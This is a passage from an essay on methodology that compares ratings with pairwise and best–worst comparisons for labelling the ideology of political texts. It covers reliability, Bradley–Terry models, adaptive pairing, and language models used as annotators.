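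When workers rated 180 terms a second time, they changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 steps. Political sentences contain many negations and modal verbs ("we should not cut taxes"), so these results are the strongest evidence that comparison might help more with political sentences than with paintings or translations.

In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, best–worst choice needed only 30% as many answers as rating to reach a reliability of 0.95. But each answer requires the worker to read four terms and make two choices. *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which four linguists looked for bias in workplace messages that praised a colleague. They needed about 25 seconds to assign a sentence to categories and 60 seconds to make a best–worst choice among four. If best–worst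 answers also took 2.4 times as long as ratings in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, the 70% saving in answers would be only a 28% saving in time.

Glenn and colleagues concluded that simple categories can provide much of what best–worst choice offers. Across 107 sentences, the share of linguists who marked a sentence as biased correlated at 0.72 with its best–worst score. They also reported a kappa of 0.32 for the categories and a correlation of 0.84 between random halves of the best–worst answers. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the kappa measures agreement between individuals while the correlation measures the consistency of pooled scores.

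Best–worst choice is particularly awkward when most texts lack the quality being judged. In a larger set of workplace messages, only 452 of 4,224 sentences showed bias, so random groups of four would often contain none, and annotators would still have to choose a "most biased" sentence. Political collections have the same problem because politicians also post holiday greetings and photographs of bridges. A rating task can offer "not applicable", but a best–worst task needs someone to remove such texts first. Glenn and colleagues did this by categorising all the sentences beforehand, so their project needed both methods.

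Adding new texts is also harder because best–worst scores are relative to the original collection. Annotators have to compare new texts with old ones to put both on the same scale.

### The size of the gain

The Spearman–Brown formula offers a rough way to put these results on a common footing. If ratings have a reliability of r₁ and comparisons have a reliability of r₂, the number of raters would have to grow by a factor of

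r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

for pooled ratings to become as reliable as comparisons pooled over the original number of judges. The last column below shows the increase this implies, treating kappa and alpha as the reliability of a single judge.

| Experiment | Statistic | Ratings | Comparisons | Extra raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations into German (Song and colleagues) | Alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 | 3% |
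| Chatbot replies (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Translations into English (Song and colleagues) | Alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 | 12% |
| Paintings (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*) | Kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 | 35% |
| Captions for one image (Minni and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.69 | 0.78 | 59% |
| Words and phrases (Kiritchenko and Mohammad) | Correlation between halves | 0.95 | 0.98 | 158% |

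In the first five rows, the same people did both tasks, and the statistic describes individual judges' verdicts on pairs. Comparison raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.09 in these rows. The largest gain came from the smallest experiment, which used different captions for the two tasks, so a typical gain is probably nearer the low end of that range. The rise from 0.305 to 0.889 in the *Question Time* study is more than six times the largest of these gains.

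These rows leave out an important benefit of comparison, because converting ratings into implied comparisons removes each judge's shift and stretch before anyone measures agreement. In a project where each judge rates a different sample of texts, those differences stay in the average scores. This may partly explain the larger gain with words and phrases, as may the five pairs that each best–worst answer settles. Such a project could therefore gain more by switching to comparison than the first five rows suggest, although correcting the ratings could recover some of the same benefit.

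None of the six rows concerns ideology. Sakaguchi and Van Durme's experiment does, but it measured agreement between individuals only for direct ratings, and the *Question Time* study collected no left-right ratings from people. Any figure for how much comparison improves agreement on left and right is therefore extrapolated from other tasks. The gain could be larger for political text because of complex sentences and the lack of a shared scale, or smaller because of long passages and rival definitions. The experiments on paintings, captions and translations can't show which of these matters more.

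## Building reference labels for political text

These experiments don't settle how much comparison helps with left–right placement, but a team that needs reference labels still has to choose a method. Suppose it wants a left–right position for each of 1,000 short political texts, either to train a classifier or to test a language model. Its early decisions limit the later ones. For example, if the judges never make an absolute judgement, the team can't use a statistical model to find the scale's zero point afterwards.

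### Definition and screening

The team needs a written definition of left and right if its labels are meant to track what parties propose, but not if they are meant to show how voters hear politicians. Without a definition, the labels depend partly on which judges the team chooses.

Breunig and Guinaudeau, in *Measuring legislators’ ideological position in large chambers using pairwise-comparisons*, did not define left and right for their respondents. They asked 24 leaders of party youth organisations to compare pairs of the 709 members of the German Bundestag and say which member held the more left-wing position. They argue that leaving the terms undefined lets the measure adapt to whatever divides left from right in a given country. But they concede that if left-wing respondents think of social policy and right-wing ones of immigration, the mix of respondents may affect the result. They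 therefore recruited from the youth wings of all six main parties and had everyone judge members of every party. A team that leaves left and right undefined needs a similar balance, and should publish its judges' politics along with the labels.

The team also has to remove texts with no political content. Judges will put a holiday greeting to the right of a socialist text and to the left of a conservative one, so it ends up in the middle of the scale with the centrist texts. A classifier trained on those scores would learn to score greetings as moderate.

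People disagree about this screening question too. In the *Question Time* study, three annotators were unanimous on fewer than half of the arguments. If each of three judges has a 70% chance of calling a borderline text political, the text passes a unanimity rule 34% of the time and a majority rule 78% of the time. Unanimity therefore gives a cleaner but less typical collection. With a majority rule, the team can publish the share of "political" votes and let users set a stricter limit.

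In *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023) built a similar check into the comparison task to measure hostility to each American party in tweets. A language model (GPT-3.5) first summarised each tweet, identified which party it was mainly about and whether it was hostile to that party, and answered "N/A" if it was about neither. The model then compared the tweets with these notes attached. Wu and colleagues liken their questions to the model to the codebook that human coders use.

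### The cost of 1,000 texts

Rating 1,000 texts three times each takes 3,000 judgements. Comparing every pair once would take 499,500 (1,000 × 999 / 2), but a project needs only a sample of the pairs. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of comparisons required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to n·ln n, where n is the number of texts. For 1,000 texts, n·ln n is about 6,900.

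This gives only the rate of growth, because the number of comparisons needed also depends on how consistent the judges are and how accurate the labels must be. Ten times as many texts would need about 13 times as many comparisons, whereas the number of possible pairs would grow a hundredfold.

Actual projects often collect somewhat more. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, report that No More Marking, a platform schools use to compare pupils' work, normally asks for 20 comparisons per item. That would be 10,000 pairs for 1,000 texts. Carlson and Montgomery's collection is about this size, with 9,489 pairs for 935 campaign advertisements.

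| Design | Judgements | Judgements per text | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ratings per text | 3,000 | 3 | 20 |
| Ten comparisons per text | 5,000 | 10 | 15 |
| n·ln n comparisons | 6,908 | 14 | 21 |
| Twenty comparisons per text | 10,000 | 20 | 31 |
| Every pair once | 499,500 | 999 | 1,526 |

The hours are based on 24 seconds per rating and 11 per comparison, the speeds of Chen and colleagues' workers in the toxicity task. If a comparison took as long as a rating, as it might when both texts are new to the judge, 6,908 comparisons would take 46 hours.

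The ratings design with the fewest judgements may also be too unreliable for reference labels. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.30, the average of three has a reliability of only 0.56. Collecting 6,908 ratings instead would give about seven per text and a reliability of 0.75.

### Links between texts

Texts can only be scored on a common scale if comparisons link every pair, either directly or through other texts. Suppose 500 of the texts date from the 1980s and 500 from the 2020s, and judges only compare texts from the same decade. An analyst could add 5 to every recent score without changing the predicted result of any comparison, so the data can't show whether politics has moved to the right. One comparison across the decades would link the two sets, but a misreading by that judge could then shift all 500 scores in one set relative to the other.

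The problem appears in the data used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026), a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics in which people compared the quality of arguments only within a topic. Each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, which is plenty, but the comparisons produce 20 separate scales. Without further information, nobody can tell whether an average argument on one topic is better than an average argument on another.

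Pairs drawn purely at random may leave some texts out. With m pairs, the expected number of texts that never appear is about

n · e^(−2m/n)

If 3,000 pairs are drawn at random from 1,000 texts, two or three texts on average will appear in no pair. With n·ln n pairs, where n is the number of texts, that average falls to about 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 texts. A simple alternative is to work in rounds of 500 pairs in which every text appears once, as Hamilton and Tawn do in their simulations. Researchers can also count how many texts they would have to remove before the rest split into separate groups. In the three collections that Licht and colleagues used, that number was between 17 and 33.

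Even a well-linked text has no finite score if it wins or loses every comparison. Software usually deals with this by adjusting the number of wins slightly. In the method that Hamilton and Tawn describe as the most common, a text with w wins in m comparisons counts as having

w + 0.3 · (1 − 2w/m)

wins. A text with 10 wins out of 20 keeps its 10, but one with 20 out of 20 drops to 19.7. If all its opponents have a score of 0, its own score is ln(19.7/0.3), or about 4.2. Had the software used 0.1 instead of 0.3, the score would be 5.3. The positions of the most extreme texts therefore depend partly on a software setting, which the team should publish.

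### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

A project can save judgements by using earlier answers to choose the next pair. If a judge has put A to the left of B and B to the left of C, comparing A with C will probably add little. *Adaptive* designs therefore concentrate on texts that seem close together. One simple version is the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, which pairs items with the same number of wins so far.

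But adaptive pairing can leave lucky results uncorrected. Suppose all 1,000 texts have exactly the same position, so every answer is a coin toss. After four Swiss rounds, about 62 texts will have won all four of their comparisons. No two of these can have been compared with each other, because one would have lost, so all their wins came against the other 938. From then on, the design mostly compares lucky texts with other lucky texts. They win about half of these comparisons, which shows that they are level with one another but does little to lower the group's estimated positions. With random pairing, they would mostly be compared with texts outside the group, lose about half the time and drift back towards the middle.

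A common measure of reliability counts this false spread as real. *Scale separation reliability* is

(variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared standard error of 1, reliability is 0.75. If adaptive pairing stretches the scores by half, their variance becomes 9. With the same standard errors, reliability rises to 0.89, although the judges have provided no better information.

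Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the reliability coefficient for adaptive comparative judgement can exceed 0.8 even for random data. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same effect in judgements of school English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, the figure fell to 0.82 (0.84 in the final analysis), and a separate study without adaptive pairing gave 0.70 (0.72 in the final analysis). The scores from the non-adaptive study correlated slightly better with an examiner's marks than the adaptive scores did, so the higher reliability did not bring greater validity.

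Hamilton and Tawn report that the platform Digital Assess responded to such findings by making its pairing less adaptive, while No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the changes the software's developers made.

Hamilton and Tawn think that abandoning adaptive pairing wastes judgements, and look for better ways to estimate the scores. They simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds and tried four statistical corrections. All four greatly reduced the bias when pairs were random, but only one worked well with Swiss pairing. That correction credits every item with a tiny fraction of an extra win over every other item, which pulls widely spread scores closer together. Bootstrapping, which estimates the bias by repeating the analysis on artificial data sets, removed most of the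 remaining bias.

For political labels, it is safer to choose pairs at random or from information outside the comparisons, such as earlier ratings. The other reliability check that Kinnear and colleagues describe as widespread is to split the judges into halves and correlate the two sets of scores. This is not a complete safeguard, because both halves would contain pairs chosen from the same early results. A team that pairs adaptively could instead set aside 30 texts and have new judges compare all 435 possible pairs.

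### Wording and ties

Half of the comparisons should ask which text is further right, and the other half which is further left. Suppose two texts have the same ideological position but one is angrier, and judges pick the angrier text 60% of the time for either question. If they were asked only which text is further right, the angrier one would look further right. With both questions, and the "further left" answers reversed by the analyst, the angrier text counts as further right in 60% of one half and 40% of the other. This averages 50%, so the bias cancels. It would not cancel if judges thought of anger as a right-wing trait, because they would then pick the calmer text as further left.

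Judges also need to know whether they may answer "equal". Wu and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both texts, citing evidence that the resulting scores correlate highly with those from more complex methods. Breunig and Guinaudeau instead used the Davidson model, which adds ties to the Bradley–Terry formula. If s is a text's strength and t measures how readily judges declare a tie,

P(tie) = t·√(s(A)·s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B) + t·√(s(A)·s(B)))

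The probability that A is further right is s(A) divided by the same denominator. With t at 0.5, judges declare a tie 20% of the time when two texts have the same score, 14% when their scores are 2 apart and 6% when they are 4 apart. About 17% of the Bundestag pairs were ties. Breunig and Guinaudeau also fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which gave very similar but less precise results. The choice of method may therefore matter less than reporting how often each judge declared a tie, which varies widely between judges.

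### The Bundestag model

Each respondent in the Bundestag study compared up to 500 pairs of members. The software chose pairs whose order did not already follow from that person's earlier answers, and respondents could mark a member as unknown. The survey produced 11,453 comparisons, less than 5% of the 250,986 possible pairs. It took respondents an average of 103 minutes and cost €1,800 in total.

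Five hundred answers from one person are not as informative as one answer each from 500 people, because that person may consistently see a particular politician as further left than others do. Breunig and Guinaudeau's model therefore includes *random effects*:

position of member i for respondent s = overall position of i + deviation of s on i

The overall positions serve as the labels, and the deviations show where respondents systematically differ. In a project on texts, they could show whether left-wing judges consistently place certain texts further right.

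Breunig and Guinaudeau conclude that their respondents were mostly unbiased, because only 2.5% of the deviations were clearly different from zero. But the average member appeared in about 32 comparisons, or between one and two per respondent, which is too few to detect most biases. They also call the deviations tiny because 95% of them fell between −0.99 and 0.92 on a scale from −10 to 10. Elsewhere, they give the scale as −3 to 3, which would make a deviation of 0.9 quite large.

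Other evidence supports the positions more strongly. They correlated at 0.85 with the self-placements of 182 members, and the known left and right wings of the Greens and Social Democrats fell in the expected order. The exception was members of the far-right AfD, who tended to place themselves near the centre. Breunig and Guinaudeau can't tell whether these members were answering strategically or using the scale differently.

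Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the 318 pairs that more than one respondent judged. Since every survey began with prominent politicians, these pairs probably included many of them, and agreement about little-known members may have been lower. Annotators of anonymous texts can't rely on a politician's reputation.

### Zero point and uncertainty

The team can restore the zero point by including about ten neutral anchors among the texts and subtracting their average score from every score. Using several anchors reduces the effect of an error in any one. Breunig and Guinaudeau similarly suggest using a head of government or a fictional politician as a common anchor to put politicians from different countries on one scale.

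Judges can also locate the zero point. The team could pick 50 texts from across the scale and ask a separate group of judges whether each is left or right of centre. If 20% say "right" for texts with a score of −1, 35% for texts at 0 and 50% for texts at 1, then the centre is at 1, and the team subtracts 1 from every score. This centre is an average for the group, whose members will not all draw the line in the same place.

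Published scores need a measure of uncertainty. The standard errors from a Bradley–Terry model normally describe each text's distance from one reference text, which makes other pairs awkward to compare. Wu and colleagues converted them into *quasi-standard errors*, which belong to single texts. The standard error of the difference between any two texts is then approximately

√(q(A)² + q(B)²)

where q is a text's quasi-standard error.

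Twenty comparisons per text leave considerable uncertainty. If a text is compared only with texts at the same position as its own, and the analyst knows their positions exactly, the standard error of its score is 1/√(20 × 0.25), or about 0.45. The difference between two such texts has a standard error of 0.63 and a 95% margin of about 1.24. If 75% of judges would put one text to the right of another, the true gap is 1.10, which is inside that margin. Scores from 10,000 comparisons are therefore precise enough to sort a collection from left to right, but often not to order two neighbouring texts. A team that wants simple "left" and "right" labels could leave out texts whose scores are within the margin of error of zero.

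The team should also publish every individual answer, with a code for each judge. Users can then tell moderate texts from divisive ones, and perspectivist researchers can train models on separate judges or groups.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

A project can use both methods. It could start with three ratings of each text, sort the texts into bands by average rating, and then collect most of its comparisons within bands and between neighbouring ones, where pairs are more informative. Because the pairs depend on the ratings, a lucky win in one comparison can't affect which pairs come next. Some random pairs from distant bands would keep the whole collection linked.

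A joint model can also combine ratings and comparisons into one score. It assigns each text one position, gives each judge's ratings their own shift and stretch, and treats comparisons as depending only on the gap between positions. The ratings then set the zero point, provided that the judges' shifts average out, and the comparisons add information about order.

A simpler version first converts the comparison scores to the rating scale by fitting a line through the two sets of scores. Suppose a text has an average rating of 40 with a standard error of 8, and its converted comparison score is 30 with a standard error of 6. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error gives the comparison score 64% of the weight. The combined label is 0.64 × 30 + 0.36 × 40, or 33.6, with a standard error of 4.8 if the two errors are independent. If the two scores are much further apart than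 their standard errors can explain, someone should reread the text before it becomes a reference label.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can rate or compare thousands of texts cheaply, but its ratings have some of the same problems as people's. Licht and colleagues asked models to rate, from 1 to 9, fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The ratings bunched strongly at a few values. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8.

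Models also used the scale differently from one another. Licht and colleagues report alphas between pairs of models ranging from 0.08 to 0.90. The lowest was between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on fear of immigration, although each model's ranking correlated moderately with the human ranking, at 0.63 and 0.68. Much of the two models' disagreement was therefore probably about which scores to assign rather than how to order the texts, as it was between Ruth and Sam.

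One remedy is to average many ratings. According to Licht and colleagues, Le Mens and Gallego averaged a model's ratings over the sentences of a document in the 2025 version of their study. Licht and colleagues say that direct ratings of this kind correlate strongly with human labels at the document level. Averaging helps with bunching, because the mean of 50 sentence ratings can take almost any value even if each rating is a multiple of ten. But it doesn't remove a consistent shift or help a project that needs a label for each sentence.

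Another remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Normally only the most likely rating appears. Suppose a model gives 6 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1. The usual rating would be 6, but the probability-weighted rating is 6.5. Weighting worked less well for Llama-3.3-70B, which put so much probability on its first choice that its weighted scores still bunched. Some commercial models also don't output all the probabilities.

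Comparisons avoid the scale, but a model's choice can depend on which text comes first and on how the prompt labels the texts. In one of Licht and colleagues' examples, the model gave one text a probability of 99.6% in the original layout but only 30.1% after they swapped the labels. They therefore presented each pair in four layouts and averaged the answers, which gave 68.8% in this example.

They then compared each method with scores from human comparisons. The table shows rank correlations for Qwen-2.5-72B, prompted with five worked examples, and for DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they *fine-tuned* (trained further) on human comparisons.

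| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by Qwen | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Probability-weighted ratings by Qwen | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 1,000 pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, trained on all available pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Comparisons gave better measurements than raw ratings, but probability-weighted ratings matched or beat comparisons, so the advantage of comparison for people did not fully carry over to these models. Human comparisons did work well for fine-tuning. During training, the model learns to give the higher score to the text people chose, and afterwards it can score new texts without further comparisons. A team with 7,000 comparisons of 1,000 texts could therefore use them to label a much larger collection.

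None of these three qualities is ideology. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, measured perceived ideology, but of organisations rather than texts. Wu asked three models which of two US federal agencies people see as more liberal, for all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies, and repeated every question three times. The resulting Bradley–Terry scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives. Wu did not ask the models for direct ratings, so we can't tell whether comparing helped. The models may also have drawn on published descriptions of the agencies' politics, and a team labelling unfamiliar texts can't count on having similar descriptions for them.

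Two of Wu's models, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, correlated at 0.92 with each other but at only 0.80 and 0.82 with the survey. They may share errors, and averaging models doesn't remove an error they all make.

Models' comparisons remain imperfect in more recent studies. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 models compare arguments for quality. The best model reached a kappa of 0.493 with people's answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at between 0.327 and 0.477. But only one person had judged each pair, so errors in the human answers would have lowered these figures even for a perfect model. The models were fairly stable, changing at most 7.75% of their answers over three runs.

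Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found that models judging generated text also produce circular triads. They gave each model k its own value σ(k) in the Bradley–Terry model, so the odds that it picks B over A depend on

(β(B) − β(A)) / σ(k)

If the gap between two texts is 1.10, a model with a σ of 1 picks the higher one 75% of the time, and a model with a σ of 3 does so 59% of the time. The analysis estimates σ from the comparisons alone and gives less weight to inconsistent models. Human judges could have the same parameter. Because the weighting depends on consistency rather than accuracy, models that all made the same mistake could still get a large weight.

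Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models perform. A team can check a new model by looking for bunched ratings and by seeing whether its choices change when the order of the texts in each pair is reversed.

### Testing a model against comparison labels

Researchers often test a model's ratings against scores from human comparisons, as Licht and colleagues did and the *Question Time* study did for left and right. Rank correlation then fairly tests whether the model orders the texts correctly, but it can't detect a constant shift like the one between Ruth and Sam.

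Tests of distance are harder to interpret. Before measuring errors, analysts must put both sets of scores on the same range, such as 0 to 1, which makes the result depend on the most extreme texts. Bradley–Terry distances also come from how often judges disagreed, and a model's rating scale need not have the same spacing. That difference in spacing may explain why comparisons look better on this measure. With five worked examples, Qwen-2.5-72B's typical error on grandstanding was 0.19 for comparisons and 0.29 for weighted ratings, although the ratings ordered the texts more accurately. Its comparisons had gone through the same statistical model as the human ones, so the two sets of scores were more likely to be spaced the same way.

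Errors in the human labels also limit how strongly a model's ratings can correlate with them. If the labels have a reliability of 0.80, even a model that rated every text at its true position would correlate with them at only √0.80, or about 0.89. Experts' direct ratings provide a useful benchmark. For the advertisements, they correlated at 0.85 with the scores from human comparisons, while Qwen-2.5-72B's ratings correlated at 0.91 with the same scores.

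When a model's ratings differ from the labels, the labels may be wrong. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of survey answers for which Qwen-2.5-72B's ratings and the human comparison scores gave strongly opposite orders. Four people, including two co-authors, then judged the pairs without knowing which order came from which source. The majority sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the human scores on one, and reached no verdict on the other 18. These were extreme cases, so the result doesn't mean that the model was better overall, but it suggests that a team should have new judges look at the largest disagreements before counting them as model errors.

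Testing whether a model's score of 50 matches the political centre requires human labels that mark where the centre is. The left-or-right answers that the team collected for 50 texts would work. If half of the judges call a text right of centre and the model rates it 65, the model's scale is probably shifted to the right of the judges' scale, however well they agree on the order of the texts.
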